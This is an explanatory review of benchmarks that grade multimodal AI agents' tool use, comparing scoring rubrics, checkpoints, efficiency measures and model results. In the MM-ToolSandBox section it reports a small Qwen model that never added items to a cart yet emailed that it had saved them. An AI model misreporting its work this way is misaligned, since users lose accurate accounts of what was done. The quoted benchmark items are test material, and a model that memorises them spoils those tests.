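A scenario counts as a success only if it passes all five criteria. The misread receipt example would pass on task completion, because the model created the expense, and on tool use validity and side effects, but it would fail on information accuracy. The judge can therefore distinguish a badly chosen call from a valid, well-chosen call that contains a false value. Neither an overall pass or fail nor Entity F1 shows this difference.

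The criteria overlap, however, so one mistake can cause a failure on two of them. The misread amount would probably fail on instruction following as well, since the judge has to check exact amounts there.

Information accuracy also has a tolerance for rounding, so the judge accepts numbers within 1% of the correct value. A model that reads 1,284 as 1,289 is only 0.4% off, so this rule, taken literally, would let the mistake through. The check for exact amounts under instruction following should catch it, and so should Entity F1 if the number has its own field.

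Under another rule, the judge does not treat a placeholder as a side effect if the tool's schema requires a value that the model doesn't have. For example, the contacts app may require an email address when the user gave none. This is fair because the model had to enter something, but a made-up address in a real contact list could cause trouble later.

The five criteria do little to test whether a call was needed, so a model could crop the same legible receipt three times and still pass. The main exception is under side effects. If the task requires the model to get information from the image, searching for it counts against the model, even if the search returns the right answer.

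### High scores on records, low success rates

Ma and colleagues tested 12 models, some with more than one reasoning setting. The table shows seven of the results. Steps include those taken by the simulated user.

| Model | Success rate | Entity F1 | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 48.8% | 0.848 | 40.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.1% | 0.847 | 42.6 |
| GPT-5.4 (high reasoning) | 41.5% | 0.865 | 36.1 |
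| Kimi 2.6 | 41.5% | 0.817 | 48.1 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 36.4% | 0.619 | 34.9 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 33.7% | 0.817 | 50.8 |
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 11.6% | 0.641 | 54.5 |

The success rates may be slightly low, since the judge was stricter than human annotators. But the two measures also rank the models differently. GPT-5.4 came closest to the expected records, yet it succeeded less often than Claude 4.5 Opus. Gemini 3.0 Flash succeeded three times as often as Qwen 3.5-4B, a small open model, but had a lower Entity F1. One possible reason is that the score is set to zero when a model changes an unrelated table, and a few zeros can lower an average a lot.

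GPT-5.4 still failed the judge's evaluation in 52% of the scenarios where it reached an Entity F1 of at least 0.8, and Claude 4.5 Opus did in 48%. In most of these failures, the model had performed the main action but had missed a detail, given false information or done something extra. Among its high-scoring scenarios, GPT-5.4 failed on information accuracy in 72 and on side effects in 32. Claude failed on information accuracy in 66 and on side effects in 22. A developer who looked only at Entity F1 would therefore miss many errors that the user would have to correct.

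Two of the strongest models, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Opus, called almost the same share of the tools on the reference path, 80.6% and 81.0%, but their success rates were 15 percentage points apart. These shares are only a rough measure of tool choice, but a gap that large must come mostly from how the models used the tools they found.

### Failures of planning and failures of perception

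To find out why models failed, Ma and colleagues sorted the failures into four categories according to the judge's verdicts on each criterion. In a task failure, the model never completed the main action. In a factual error, it passed on task completion but failed on information accuracy. In incomplete execution, it passed both criteria but failed on instruction following, for example by leaving out one of several items. In uncontrolled behaviour, it failed only the side-effects criterion.

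| Model | Failures | Factual error | Task failure | Incomplete execution | Uncontrolled behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 132 | 70 (53%) | 31 (23%) | 19 (14%) | 12 (9%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 151 | 76 (50%) | 35 (23%) | 20 (13%) | 20 (13%) |
| Kimi 2.6 | 151 | 74 (49%) | 51 (34%) | 14 (9%) | 12 (8%) |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 167 | 85 (51%) | 53 (32%) | 12 (7%) | 17 (10%) |

Ma and colleagues interpret the factual errors as failures to read the images correctly. The verdicts alone do not establish this, because a model can also fail on information accuracy through an arithmetic mistake or by copying the wrong line from a tool's result. A closer look at Claude 4.5 Opus's 70 factual errors gives more direct evidence, since the model misidentified an object in 29 of them and misread fine text in 16. Those 45 errors are about a third of all its failures. Some of the other 25 factual errors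 may have been visual mistakes too.

A model may also misidentify a building or product that it perceives clearly, because it lacks the information to name it. Judging its tool use therefore depends on the cause of the error, since a crop can help with small print, but an unfamiliar object calls for a search.

The mix of failures changes with model size. Among the Qwen 3.5 models, task failures made up 51% of failures for the model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and 30% for the one with 27 billion, where factual errors were the largest group at 51%. In one example of poor planning, the 9-billion-parameter model correctly identified three baby products in the user's photos but never added them to the shopping cart. It then sent an email saying that it had saved them.

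Ma and colleagues conclude that small models fail at deciding what to do, while large ones fail at perceiving what they see. Perception does not get worse as models grow, even though it accounts for a larger share of failures. Multiplying each share by the number of failures gives about 116 task failures for the smallest Qwen model, 50 for the 27-billion-parameter one and 31 for Claude 4.5 Opus, so planning improved a great deal. Perception improved slowly or not at all, with about 86 factual errors for the 27-billion-parameter model, 85 for the largest Qwen model and 70 for Claude.

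The categories also undercount the small models' misreadings. An error counts as factual only if the model completed the main action, so a run in which the model misreads an image and then gets stuck is counted only as a task failure. Small models may therefore be as bad at reading images as at planning, or worse.

Ma and colleagues caution that their conclusion about perception rests on the judge's verdicts, not on a controlled test. Such a test could run each scenario once with the images and once with their contents typed out. If perception were the main obstacle, most of the factual errors should disappear in the second version. The check in which Claude 4.5 Opus received the expected results is similar, but it also revealed which tools to use and what the records should look like, so it cannot separate the effects of perception and planning.

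### Newer models

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models, so the success rates above are probably too low for the best current models. There appear to be no published MM-ToolSandBox scores for these newer ones. Apple has also used the environment to train models with 2 to 8 billion parameters to use visual tools, alongside other tasks (Gao, Tian and colleagues, 2026, *MintAct*).

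*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 short questions that are easy for people, 316 of them with an image. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. A separate model judge attributed 73% of all wrong answers to visual perception. The most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path in an image (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). A model that misjudges positions may also put a crop box in the wrong place.

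Models were less reliable when they had to be right every time. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and Kelly and colleagues estimated how often a model would answer all four correctly four times in a row. On the groups that test vision, the estimate was 90.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.4% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Consistency matters in MM-ToolSandBox because one wrong value fails a scenario. If a task requires six values from images and a model reads each one correctly 97% of the time, independently of the others, it will get all six right about 83% of the time.

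More reasoning may not help much with this. Raising the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high improved its consistency by 42.4 points on mathematical and algorithmic questions but only 3.1 points on vision questions. In MM-ToolSandBox, GPT-5.4's success rate rose from 29.1% without reasoning to 41.5% with high reasoning. If the same pattern holds there, most of that gain came from better planning.

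These results probably overstate how often current models misread ordinary pictures, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. The judge that labelled the causes, Claude Fable 5.2, was also one of the models tested, although a second judge from Google chose the same cause in 84% of cases. Models also showed consistent weaknesses on *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people. The models in *Humanity's First Exam* had no tools, so its results cannot show how many of the mistakes a well-placed crop would have prevented.

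## Rubrics and checkpoints written for each task: VisualToolBench, Agentic-MME and VTC-Bench

MM-ToolSandBox judges every scenario by the same five criteria. For other benchmarks, people decide task by task what a model should find in the image and how it might do so. VisualToolBench gives each task a weighted rubric, Agentic-MME sets checkpoints along a human solution, and VTC-Bench counts how many of a model's calls led to its answer.

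### VisualToolBench: weighted and critical criteria

*Beyond Seeing* (Guo, Tyagi and colleagues, 2025) presents VisualToolBench, a set of 1,204 tasks from the data company Scale AI. About half are single questions, and the rest are multi-turn conversations. The model has six tools. The most important one runs Python code to edit an image, for example by cropping or rotating it. The others run ordinary code, calculate, search the web, read web pages and look up past weather. The tasks include no instructions about which tool to use.

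The person who writes a task also writes its rubric, with six or seven criteria on average. Each criterion has a weight from 1 to 5. A model judge decides whether the response meets each one, with no partial credit, and the score runs from 0 to 1:

score = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

Criteria with a weight of 4 or 5 are critical. A response passes only if it meets all of them, whatever its score.

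In one task, the user sends a photo of a menu and asks for the price of a gluten-free 14-inch pizza with olives. The menu price is $13 and the crust costs $3 more, so the answer is $16. Gemini 2.5 Pro edited the image, used the calculator and answered $17 because it misread the menu price as $14.

| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises that this is a one-topping pizza | 3 | Yes |
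| "identifies the price of a one-topping 14" pizza to be $13" | 4 (critical) | No |
| "adds $3 for the gluten-free crust" | 3 | Yes |
| "reports $16 as the price of the pizza" | 5 (critical) | No |
| Explains how it calculated the price | 2 | Yes |

The score is (3 + 3 + 2) / 17 = 0.47, so the response fails. All nine lost points come from one misread digit, which made both the menu price and the total wrong.

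The rubric gives credit for showing work. If a model replied only "$16" and the judge credited only what the response states, the reply would meet one criterion and score 5/17, or 0.29. This correct reply would score lower than the wrong answer, and it would also fail because it doesn't mention the $13.

### What these criteria can show about a call

None of the five criteria mentions a tool. The second checks a fact that a good crop should have revealed, so it tests the call only indirectly. A model that read the price from the whole menu would get full marks without making a call. Guo and colleagues sort criteria into visual understanding, truthfulness, instruction following, reasoning and presentation, with no category for tool use. Task writers also supply an example sequence of calls, but it doesn't affect either score.

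A developer who sees that Gemini missed the $13 therefore can't tell why. The model may have cropped the wrong part of the menu, which would be an error in the tool call's arguments, or cropped the right part and misread it.

This makes the judge's job easy, because the criterion already contains the right price and the judge can look for "$13" in the response without reading the menu. The judge is OpenAI's o4-mini, which agrees with people about 88% of the time, according to the benchmark's leaderboard page, Scale Labs' *VisualToolBench (VTB)*. Agreement is above 90% on objective criteria and about 78% on subjective ones. Still, judging errors add up when a pass depends on several criteria.

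### Results and the number of calls

The best of the first 16 models, GPT-5 with extended reasoning, passed 18.68% of the tasks, and 11 models passed fewer than 10%. These rates are low partly because task writers tried each task on o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and kept it only if at least two of them failed. This also puts those three models at a disadvantage against models that weren't used to select tasks.

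Newer models do much better. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 is first on Scale Labs' leaderboard with 44.77%, followed by GPT-5.4 with 29.17% and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 28.97%. The leaderboard has no results for GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, so the best current rate may be higher.

The benchmark stops a model after 20 calls, whereas human solutions usually need fewer than five. Scale Labs takes this as a sign that models are inefficient, but the limit doesn't show how many calls models make. The published totals for calls conflict. Guo and colleagues report 6,004 for o3 and 3,805 for GPT-5, or about five and three per task, which is close to the human figure. Scale Labs reports 16,116 for o3 and 10,212 for GPT-5, or about 13 and eight per task.

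In both sources, o3 made about 58% more calls than GPT-5. It also passed fewer tasks. But GPT-5 often combined several image operations in one call, so it edited images more with fewer calls. When models can write code, any measure that counts calls can therefore misrepresent how much image editing they do. Extra calls don't lower a VisualToolBench score as long as the model stays under the limit.

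### Agentic-MME: checking the returned image

*Agentic-MME* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines the tool calls themselves. The benchmark has 418 tasks, 13 image tools and four web tools. Nearly half the tasks need one image operation, such as a crop. In the hardest fifth, the model must go back and forth between the image and the web, for example to identify a blurred logo.

To write a task, an annotator asked a strong model such as Gemini 3 Pro to describe a picture and looked for details the model missed or invented. The annotator then cropped or enhanced the picture until the model could see the detail, and wrote a question about it. For each step of the solution, annotators recorded its purpose, the tool, the resulting image, and a short question that should be answerable from that image. The benchmark has more than 2,000 checkpoints built from these records.

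For image operations, there are two kinds of checkpoint:

- The first tests whether the model called the intended tool at the right step. If the model writes code instead of calling named tools, software analyses the code to identify the operations.
- The second tests whether the returned image contains the evidence. A model judge receives the image and the annotator's question, such as "What is the road name shown in this crop?", and software compares its reply with the expected answer.

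The second test avoids the difficulty of comparing crop boxes by their text or coordinates. A box larger than the annotator's, or a crop of a crop, passes if the road name is legible. A wrong image index usually fails because the resulting picture won't show the name. However, the 418 tasks have only 430 images in total, so the model seldom has to choose among several photos from the user and mostly chooses between the original and its own edited versions.

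If a model produces several images, the checkpoint passes when any one of them contains the evidence. Wei and colleagues reason that the model has then seen the evidence, since all the images stay in its context. The rule fairly tests what the model has seen, but it doesn't penalize bad tool arguments. A model that crops nine wrong regions before the right one gets the same result as a model that crops the right one first.

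It also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. Some checkpoints use yes-or-no questions, such as whether a crop clearly shows a red mailbox. If a judge wrongly accepts 5% of bad crops and its errors are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one of ten bad crops will pass. A question that asks for a name is much harder to pass by luck.

A separate group of checkpoints covers web searches. The judge accepts a broad query unless it is about the wrong thing, and then checks whether the results contain the expected information. Whether a search passes therefore depends partly on the search engine, which may return the right page for a vague query and miss it for a careful one.

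### The right tool with the wrong arguments

The two image tests often give very different results. The table shows percentages for selected models, which either called named tools or wrote code. Level 1 tasks are the easiest and level 3 the hardest.

| Model and method | Level | Intended tool called | Evidence in returned image | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, named tools | 1 | 77.9 | 43.2 | 70.6 |
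| Gemini 3 Pro, named tools | 3 | 87.5 | 28.8 | 33.3 |
| Thyme, code | 1 | 63.3 | 13.0 | 27.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, named tools | 3 | 48.8 | 48.4 | 10.1 |
| GPT-5.2, named tools | 1 | 79.0 | 39.1 | 49.0 |
| GPT-5.2, code | 1 | 7.6 | 21.1 | 45.3 |

Gemini 3 Pro had the best overall accuracy, 56.3%, compared with 93.8% for people. On the hardest tasks it nearly always called the intended tool, but the returned images contained the evidence at fewer than a third of the checkpoints. Most of this gap between calling the right tool and getting the evidence probably comes from bad arguments, such as a box around the wrong region. Thyme, a small open model trained to edit images with code, shows the same pattern on easy tasks. A grader who checked only the choice of tool would rate both models far too highly.

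When GPT-5.2 used code, the evidence appeared almost three times as often as the intended tool. The model may have revealed the evidence with a different operation, or the software may have failed to recognise its code. Either way, the first test undercounts successful tool use. GPT-5.2's overall score for image checkpoints rose from 10.4 with code to 58.1 with named tools, but its accuracy rose only from 31.2% to 35.0%.

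This also weakens Wei and colleagues' conclusion that Qwen's arguments are reliable, which they infer from its nearly equal scores of 48.8 and 48.4. If a model can pass the second test without passing the first, the two scores may come from different checkpoints.

The choice of judge made little difference to the overall image score for Gemini 3 Pro's responses. Three model judges gave scores between 63.3 and 65.6, and human experts gave 64.8. The judges may still have disagreed about individual images, but their similar averages make a large bias for or against this model unlikely.

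Wei and colleagues also sorted the failures of five models by their earliest or most serious cause. In 26% to 48% of failures, the model never made a necessary image call. In another 22% to 30%, it made one that didn't reveal the evidence, usually because it edited the wrong region. In at most 2.5%, it misread an image that did show the evidence.

Guo and colleagues, by contrast, attribute 72% to 82% of failures on VisualToolBench to visual perception. The results differ partly because the two analyses classify errors differently. If a model crops the wrong part of a menu and reports the wrong price, that is a perception error under one scheme and a tool error under the other. Wei and colleagues also kept only tasks that a strong model could solve when given the right images, which removed many pictures that are hard to read even after a good crop.

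### Counting calls against a human solution

Agentic-MME measures excess calls with a score called Overthink:

Overthink = max(0, *C*model − *C*human) / (*C*human + 1)

Here *C* is the number of calls, or blocks of code, that produce a new result. If the human solution has two calls and the model makes five, the score is 3/3 = 1. The same three extra calls would give a score of 3/2 = 1.5 if the human solution had one call, and 3/5 = 0.6 if it had four. A model that makes fewer calls than the human solution scores 0, the best possible score.

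The human solutions average 2.15 calls. The next table covers models that wrote code, and its last column applies the formula to each model's average number of calls.

| Model | Calls per task | Correct answers | Published Overthink | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyesV2 | 1.98 | 22.5% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.50 | 31.2% | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| Qwen3.5-plus | 7.72 | 44.5% | 3.59 | 1.77 |
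| Qwen3-VL-235B | 8.66 | 28.5% | 4.03 | 2.07 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9.28 | 49.5% | 2.26 | 2.26 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 9.43 | 35.0% | 2.31 | 2.31 |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.13 | 33.5% | 5.64 | 3.17 |

The published scores for Qwen3.5-plus, Qwen3-VL-235B and GPT-5-mini don't fit the formula. Each equals the model's number of calls divided by 2.15, so Wei and colleagues seem to have used two calculations in one table. This makes Qwen3-VL-235B appear much more wasteful than Gemini 3 Pro, although it made fewer calls. The same three models' scores are also inflated with named tools.

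The other scores match the formula only when it is applied to averages, which creates a second problem. DeepEyesV2, a small model trained to use image tools, scores a perfect 0.00 because it makes fewer calls on average than humans do. It could still have made five calls on some tasks that needed one, and none on others that needed three. Scoring each task before averaging would reveal this.

A good Overthink score is also weak evidence of quality, since DeepEyesV2 had one despite giving the fewest correct answers in the table. The score is informative only alongside the model's accuracy and checkpoint results.

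### VTC-Bench: which calls led to the answer

*VTC-Bench* (Zhu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) looks at what each call contributed. The benchmark has 680 questions and 32 operations from OpenCV, an image-processing library. The operations range from rotating a picture to detecting edges and measuring areas. Gemini 3 Pro drafted a reference sequence of calls for every question, and experts checked it. The sequences average 5.04 calls, with a maximum of ten.

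The tool call rate is the share of tasks in which the model makes at least one call. It shows whether a model uses its tools at all, but not whether the model needed them.

To calculate efficiency, Zhu and colleagues start from the final answer and work back to the original image, keeping only the calls that led to the answer. They call this shortest sequence the effective toolchain. Then, across all tasks:

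efficiency = total effective calls / total calls

Suppose a user asks how many red buttons are in a tilted photo. The model straightens the photo, selects the red areas and counts them. It also blurs the photo and plots its colours, but uses neither result. Three of its five calls are effective, so its efficiency on this task is 60%.

Because the formula adds up all calls before dividing, long runs count more than short ones. If the model also solved a second task with one effective call, its efficiency would be 4/6, or 67%, although the average of the two tasks' efficiencies would be 80%. A few very long runs could therefore account for much of a model's low score.

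A third measure, the mean absolute error, is the average difference in the number of calls between the model's sequence and the reference, with too few calls counting as much as too many. If the reference for the button task had four calls, the error would be 1.

| Model | Tool call rate | Calls per task | Effective calls | Efficiency | Length error | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
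| GPT-5.2 | 94.3% | 13.23 | 2.22 | 16.8% | 9.96 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.0% | 5.04 | 1.84 | 36.5% | 3.87 | 51.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.2% | 1.89 | 1.20 | 63.5% | 3.26 | 50.7% |
| DeepEyes | 66.3% | 1.90 | 1.21 | 63.7% | 4.09 | 29.3% |

Gemini 3 Pro makes 5.04 calls per task, exactly the reference average, but its length error is 3.87. It makes too many calls on some tasks and too few on others, and these errors cancel out in the average. The Overthink scores have the same weakness.

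DeepEyes has the highest efficiency in the table and the fewest correct answers. A call counts as effective if the answer depended on it, even if its arguments were wrong. If a model selects the orange areas instead of the red ones and then counts them, both calls are effective but the answer is wrong. Efficiency measures how much work the model discarded, so graders need another test to check whether the rest was correct.

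### Wrong tools and unverified outputs

Zhu and colleagues describe two kinds of failure in detail. In the first, the model chose tools for drawing circles and lines when the task called for measuring positions in the image. It also gave those tools the wrong arguments, because it guessed the coordinates instead of extracting them first. Both errors came from the model relying on its own faulty impression of the image.

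In the second, the model looked only superficially at a tool's output before basing its answer on it. It didn't compare the output with the original picture and missed the correct target. The mistake was trusting the output, so a grader could find nothing wrong with the choice of tool.

These are single examples, so they don't show how common each failure is. But Zhu and colleagues also found that models relied on a few familiar operations, such as zooming and rotating, and rarely used most of the 32 tools. Giving three models the names of the tools in the reference sequence improved performance only modestly. Choosing the right tools is evidently not enough, because the model must still order the calls and set their arguments.

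The second failure exposes a conflict within the benchmark. If a model cropped the original picture to check a doubtful result and the crop confirmed it, the answer would not depend on that crop. Working back from the answer would therefore probably leave the crop out, and the model would lose points for a sensible check, as it would with Agent-X's tool precision.

### Is a human's call count a fair standard?

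A human solution is useful for spotting extreme waste. When GPT-5-mini makes 12 calls on tasks that people solved with two, some of those calls are almost certainly unnecessary. Smaller differences are much harder to interpret.

An Agentic-MME reference solution, like those in GTA and M³-Bench, benefits from hindsight because its author chose a detail first and then wrote the question around it. The formula counts two exploratory crops before the right one as excess, though they may be a sensible way to search a large photo. Other people later solved each task without seeing the reference, and their call counts would be a fairer standard because they also had to search.

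People also look more closely at parts of a picture by moving their eyes or leaning towards the screen, which the count of tool calls doesn't include. A model may receive a reduced version of a large image, so a crop can be its only way to see small print.

In other cases the model needs less help than a human does. One Agentic-MME question asks which arm someone in a blue hat is raising. The human solution crops the image to that person and then sharpens the crop to make the arm easier for people to see. A model might see the arm clearly without the sharpening. Gemini 3 Pro answered 42.9% of the easiest tasks correctly with no tools. On those tasks it would score 0 for Overthink, the best possible score, but miss every checkpoint that requires an image call.

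The number of calls also depends on the tools. With named tools, GPT-5.2 averaged 2.98 calls on Agentic-MME, compared with 2.15 in the human solutions. On VTC-Bench, where each operation does less, it averaged 13.23, compared with 5.04 in the reference solutions. Those reference solutions may be too long, since Gemini 3 Flash made fewer than two calls per task and did almost as well as Gemini 3 Pro did with five. This suggests that five calls often aren't necessary, but it doesn't prove that two are enough, because many questions are multiple choice and Flash got 46.5% right without tools.

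Wei and colleagues tested whether the human solutions help models. When they gave Gemini 3 Flash a description of each step and the correct intermediate images, its accuracy rose from 52.2% to 76.2%. This is good evidence that the solutions are sound, but it doesn't show that they are the shortest or best route for the model. The images alone raised Gemini's accuracy to only 58.4%. On the hardest tasks, they lowered Qwen3-VL-235B's accuracy from 19.2% to 13.8%, a difference of about four tasks that may be due to chance.

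A human count is therefore better as a rough reference than as a target. A fairer standard would account for what each model can see without tools, as the benchmark AdaptMMBench does in its definition of need.

### Are task-specific criteria worth their cost?

Agentic-MME's 418 tasks each took more than ten hours of human work, for a total of over 4,000 hours, or more than two years of full-time work for one person. A general rubric takes far less work and can be used on new tasks immediately, whereas task-specific criteria can't be reused and become less useful as models learn to solve the tasks.

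They can also contain mistakes. One Agentic-MME task asks for a calculation based on the number of ice hockey players in a photo, including those shown on the large screen. The reference counts 16 players on the screen but never uses that number. A model that skipped that count could lose a checkpoint and still match the expected answer, while one that followed the instruction literally would get a different answer.

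For image tools, though, writing checkpoints for each task has a large benefit. A judge told only to check that the arguments are correct has to find the evidence in the picture itself. If the judge is asked about the road name in a crop and given the correct name, it has a much simpler comparison to make. Developers who want to know why a model fails should probably write such checkpoints for a small set of tasks and test whether the returned image contains the evidence. Checking which tool the model used adds less, because that check can reject a different tool that works.

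Google's Multimodal Knowledge Agent benchmark, released in November 2026, also has detailed criteria for each task but grades only the finished work. Its 200 tasks require models to produce reports, spreadsheets, marked-up images and other work from files such as floor plans and medical scans. According to Artificial Analysis' *Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark* (2026), each task has about 70 weighted criteria, and a model judge applies them to the files the tested model submits. The tested model can take up to 250 turns to run code, search the web and view images. A needless crop or a poor query lowers its score only if it makes the finished work worse.

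The benchmark's cost figures do reveal waste. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 edges Gemini 4 Carbon on Google's benchmark*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.3% at an average cost of $35.28 per task, while Gemini 4 Carbon scored 71.9% at $5.63. Google's researchers consider the difference in scores too small to be meaningful. Measuring cost per task doesn't require a human solution or a decision about which calls were necessary. But cost also depends on each company's prices and how much text the model writes, so it can't show whether Fable made more unnecessary calls than Carbon.

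## Whether this model needed the tool: AdaptMMBench

A weaker model may need to crop an image to read a street sign that a stronger model can read without cropping. *AdaptMMBench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines need separately for each model, by testing what it can do without tools.

### How the benchmark sorts questions

The benchmark has 1,420 questions about photographs, charts and documents, screenshots, science and mathematics. Its tools enlarge part of an image or correct the image, for example by rotating it or raising the contrast. The researchers rotated or darkened some of the images so that they would need correcting. The main results cover 1,300 questions and exclude the other 120, which are geometry problems that call for drawing extra lines.

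Each model answers the questions under three conditions:

1. without tools
2. with tools, which it may use or ignore
3. without tools, but with the correct enlargement or repaired picture supplied

A question is labelled "tool-redundant" for a model that answers it correctly in the first run, and "tool-required" for a model that doesn't. GPT-5 had 532 tool-required questions and Gemini 3 Pro had 301. The second run shows whether the model chose to use a tool, and the third estimates how well it could do if it always obtained the right image.

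### Scoring the decision

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 40 of which it gets wrong without tools. Its decisions in the second run might look like this:

| | Used a tool | Did not use a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tool-required | 30 (true positives, TP) | 10 (false negatives, FN) |
| Tool-redundant | 20 (false positives, FP) | 40 (true negatives, TN) |

Zhang and colleagues score these decisions with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

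MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

Here the score is (30 × 40 − 20 × 10) / √(50 × 40 × 60 × 50) = 1,000 / 2,449 = 0.41. A score of 1 means every decision agrees with the label, 0 is chance level, and −1 means every decision disagrees with the label. The score does not depend on whether the final answer is right.

The share of correct decisions, 70% in this example, would be simpler than MCC but misleading. DeepEyes, a small model trained to zoom in on images, used a tool on every question. That was correct 51% of the time, but its MCC is 0 because its tool use didn't vary with need. Gemini 3 Pro was correct less often, 45% of the time, but its MCC is 0.24 because it used tools more often when it needed them.

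The next table gives results for six of the 11 models. The first two columns come from the published counts, and the last three show the percentage of correct answers in each run.

| Model | Used tools when required | Used tools when redundant | MCC | No tools | Optional tools | Correct image supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91% | 51% | 0.41 | 59.1 | 78.7 | 88.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 76% | 47% | 0.26 | 71.1 | 75.0 | 90.1 |
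| Gemini 3 Pro | 94% | 70% | 0.24 | 76.9 | 86.3 | 89.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 58% | 52% | 0.06 | 56.3 | 61.5 | 76.9 |
| Thyme | 3% | 3% | 0.01 | 51.9 | 55.2 | 67.9 |
| DeepEyes | 100% | 100% | 0.00 | 49.2 | 53.1 | 65.7 |

Larger models were better at deciding whether to use a tool. Within the Qwen3-VL family, MCC rose from 0.06 for the smallest model to 0.26 for the largest. But even GPT-5, which had the best score, used tools on half the questions it could answer without them. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) also found that models often call tools on questions they can solve unaided.

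### Good decisions and good answers

Across the 11 models in Zhang and colleagues' tables, the correlation between MCC and accuracy is 0.73, which is fairly strong, although they describe the link as relatively weak. The correlation mostly reflects the gap between large and small models, and MCC predicts accuracy much less well among models of similar strength. AdaptVision, a small model trained to use tools selectively, had an MCC of 0.17 and answered 53.3% of questions correctly, while Thyme had an MCC of almost zero and answered 55.2% correctly. Gemini 3 Pro also answered more questions correctly than GPT-5, despite having a lower MCC.

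One reason is that a needless call usually does less damage than a missing one. Gemini used tools needlessly on 703 questions and failed to use them on only 17 that required them. The figures for GPT-5 were 392 and 50. Gemini's tendency to overuse tools may suit a user who cares mainly about correct answers better than one who pays for each call.

In AdaptMMBench's analysis of GPT-5's errors, needless tool use caused 8.3% of the wrong answers, or about 23 of 277. GPT-5 used tools needlessly 392 times, so only about 6% of those uses led to a wrong answer. In one case, the model could count the icons on a screen by looking, but it wrote code to detect their edges and got the wrong number. Another 7.0% of the errors disappeared when the researchers forced the model to use a tool it had not used.

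Badly executed calls accounted for far more of the errors, at 42.3%. For example, GPT-5 zoomed in on question 235 of a document when it needed question 238, and it misread "831K" as "83K" after failing to turn a picture the right way up. Improving GPT-5's arguments would therefore raise accuracy more than improving its decisions about when to call a tool.

Giving the model the correct image shows how much room for improvement remains. Qwen3-VL-235B gained 3.9 percentage points when it could use tools and 19.0 when it received the correct image. Part of that gap arises because the model no longer has to work out where to look, which is often the hardest part of the task.

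### The judge's instructions for calls and steps

MCC treats tool use as one decision per question, so it can't show whether the individual calls were good. Zhang and colleagues therefore had GPT-5 judge the calls and the reasoning steps, with separate instructions for each. They judged only the open models, because they could not see the full reasoning of GPT-5 and Gemini.

For each call, the judge sees the reasoning that led to it and the output, and applies two criteria:

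- **Tool invocation correctness**: the call is valid and properly formatted, and it fits both the tool's definition and the reasoning step.
- **Output validation**: the output does what that step was meant to do, even if it doesn't solve the whole problem.

A model's tool effectiveness is the share of its calls that meet both criteria. In one example, Qwen3-VL-235B has to read the writing on a woman's shirt. Its first zoom shows the woman. The second, meant to enlarge a patch on her chest, shows the grey fabric of a man's shirt, and the third repeats the second. The model then stops using the tool and reads "M5" from the original photo, which is essentially the right answer. The judge accepts only the first call, so the model scores 1/3.

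The second crop box lies entirely outside the first. The model probably measured the second box's coordinates on the enlarged picture, but the image index in the call still pointed to the original. The judge briefly explains that the crop showed the wrong person, but the score doesn't show whether the image index, the box or the tool was wrong.

Neither criterion measures whether the model needed the tool. A single score for tool use would have hidden the difference between how well Qwen3-VL-8B called tools and when it called them. Its tool effectiveness was 92%, but its Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) was 0.06, so it was hardly more likely to call a tool when it needed help.

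The second set of instructions covers key steps. GPT-5 drafted a list of steps for each question, and people checked it. The judge divides the model's reasoning into steps and compares them with the list. Specific values have to match, and a step fails if its tool call went wrong. The model is allowed to skip something obvious. Key step coverage is meant to measure how far the model gets along the list before its first failure.

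In another example, the question is whether audio is playing, and the screen shows a pause button. Qwen3-VL-235B finds the button and recognises the icon, but concludes that the audio is paused. A pause button normally means the audio is playing. The model completes three of the five steps and scores 0.60.

Across the nine open models, key step coverage correlates with accuracy at 0.96, compared with 0.59 for MCC. Some of that correlation comes from how coverage is scored. The judge knows the correct answer, and the last step in that example is to choose it, so a model that answers wrongly can hardly get full marks.

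### When every tool is irrelevant

A simpler test of need doesn't take the model's ability into account. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard text-only test of tool use. In its irrelevance detection tasks, none of the tools on offer suits the request, so any call is wrong. One task, reproduced in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026), asks for the area of a triangle and offers only a tool that calculates body mass index. The model passes if it replies in ordinary text or explains that the tool doesn't fit.

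*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) reports average scores of 80.2% for leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 62.5% for open models. The leading models therefore called an irrelevant tool about one time in five. Stronger models released since then may do better.

The mistakes often start when a tool superficially resembles what the task requires. In *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026), a model that was asked about traffic laws in Texas called a tool for searching lawsuits. But the three models compared there, all trained specifically to call functions, made such mistakes on only 6 to 17 of 240 tasks.

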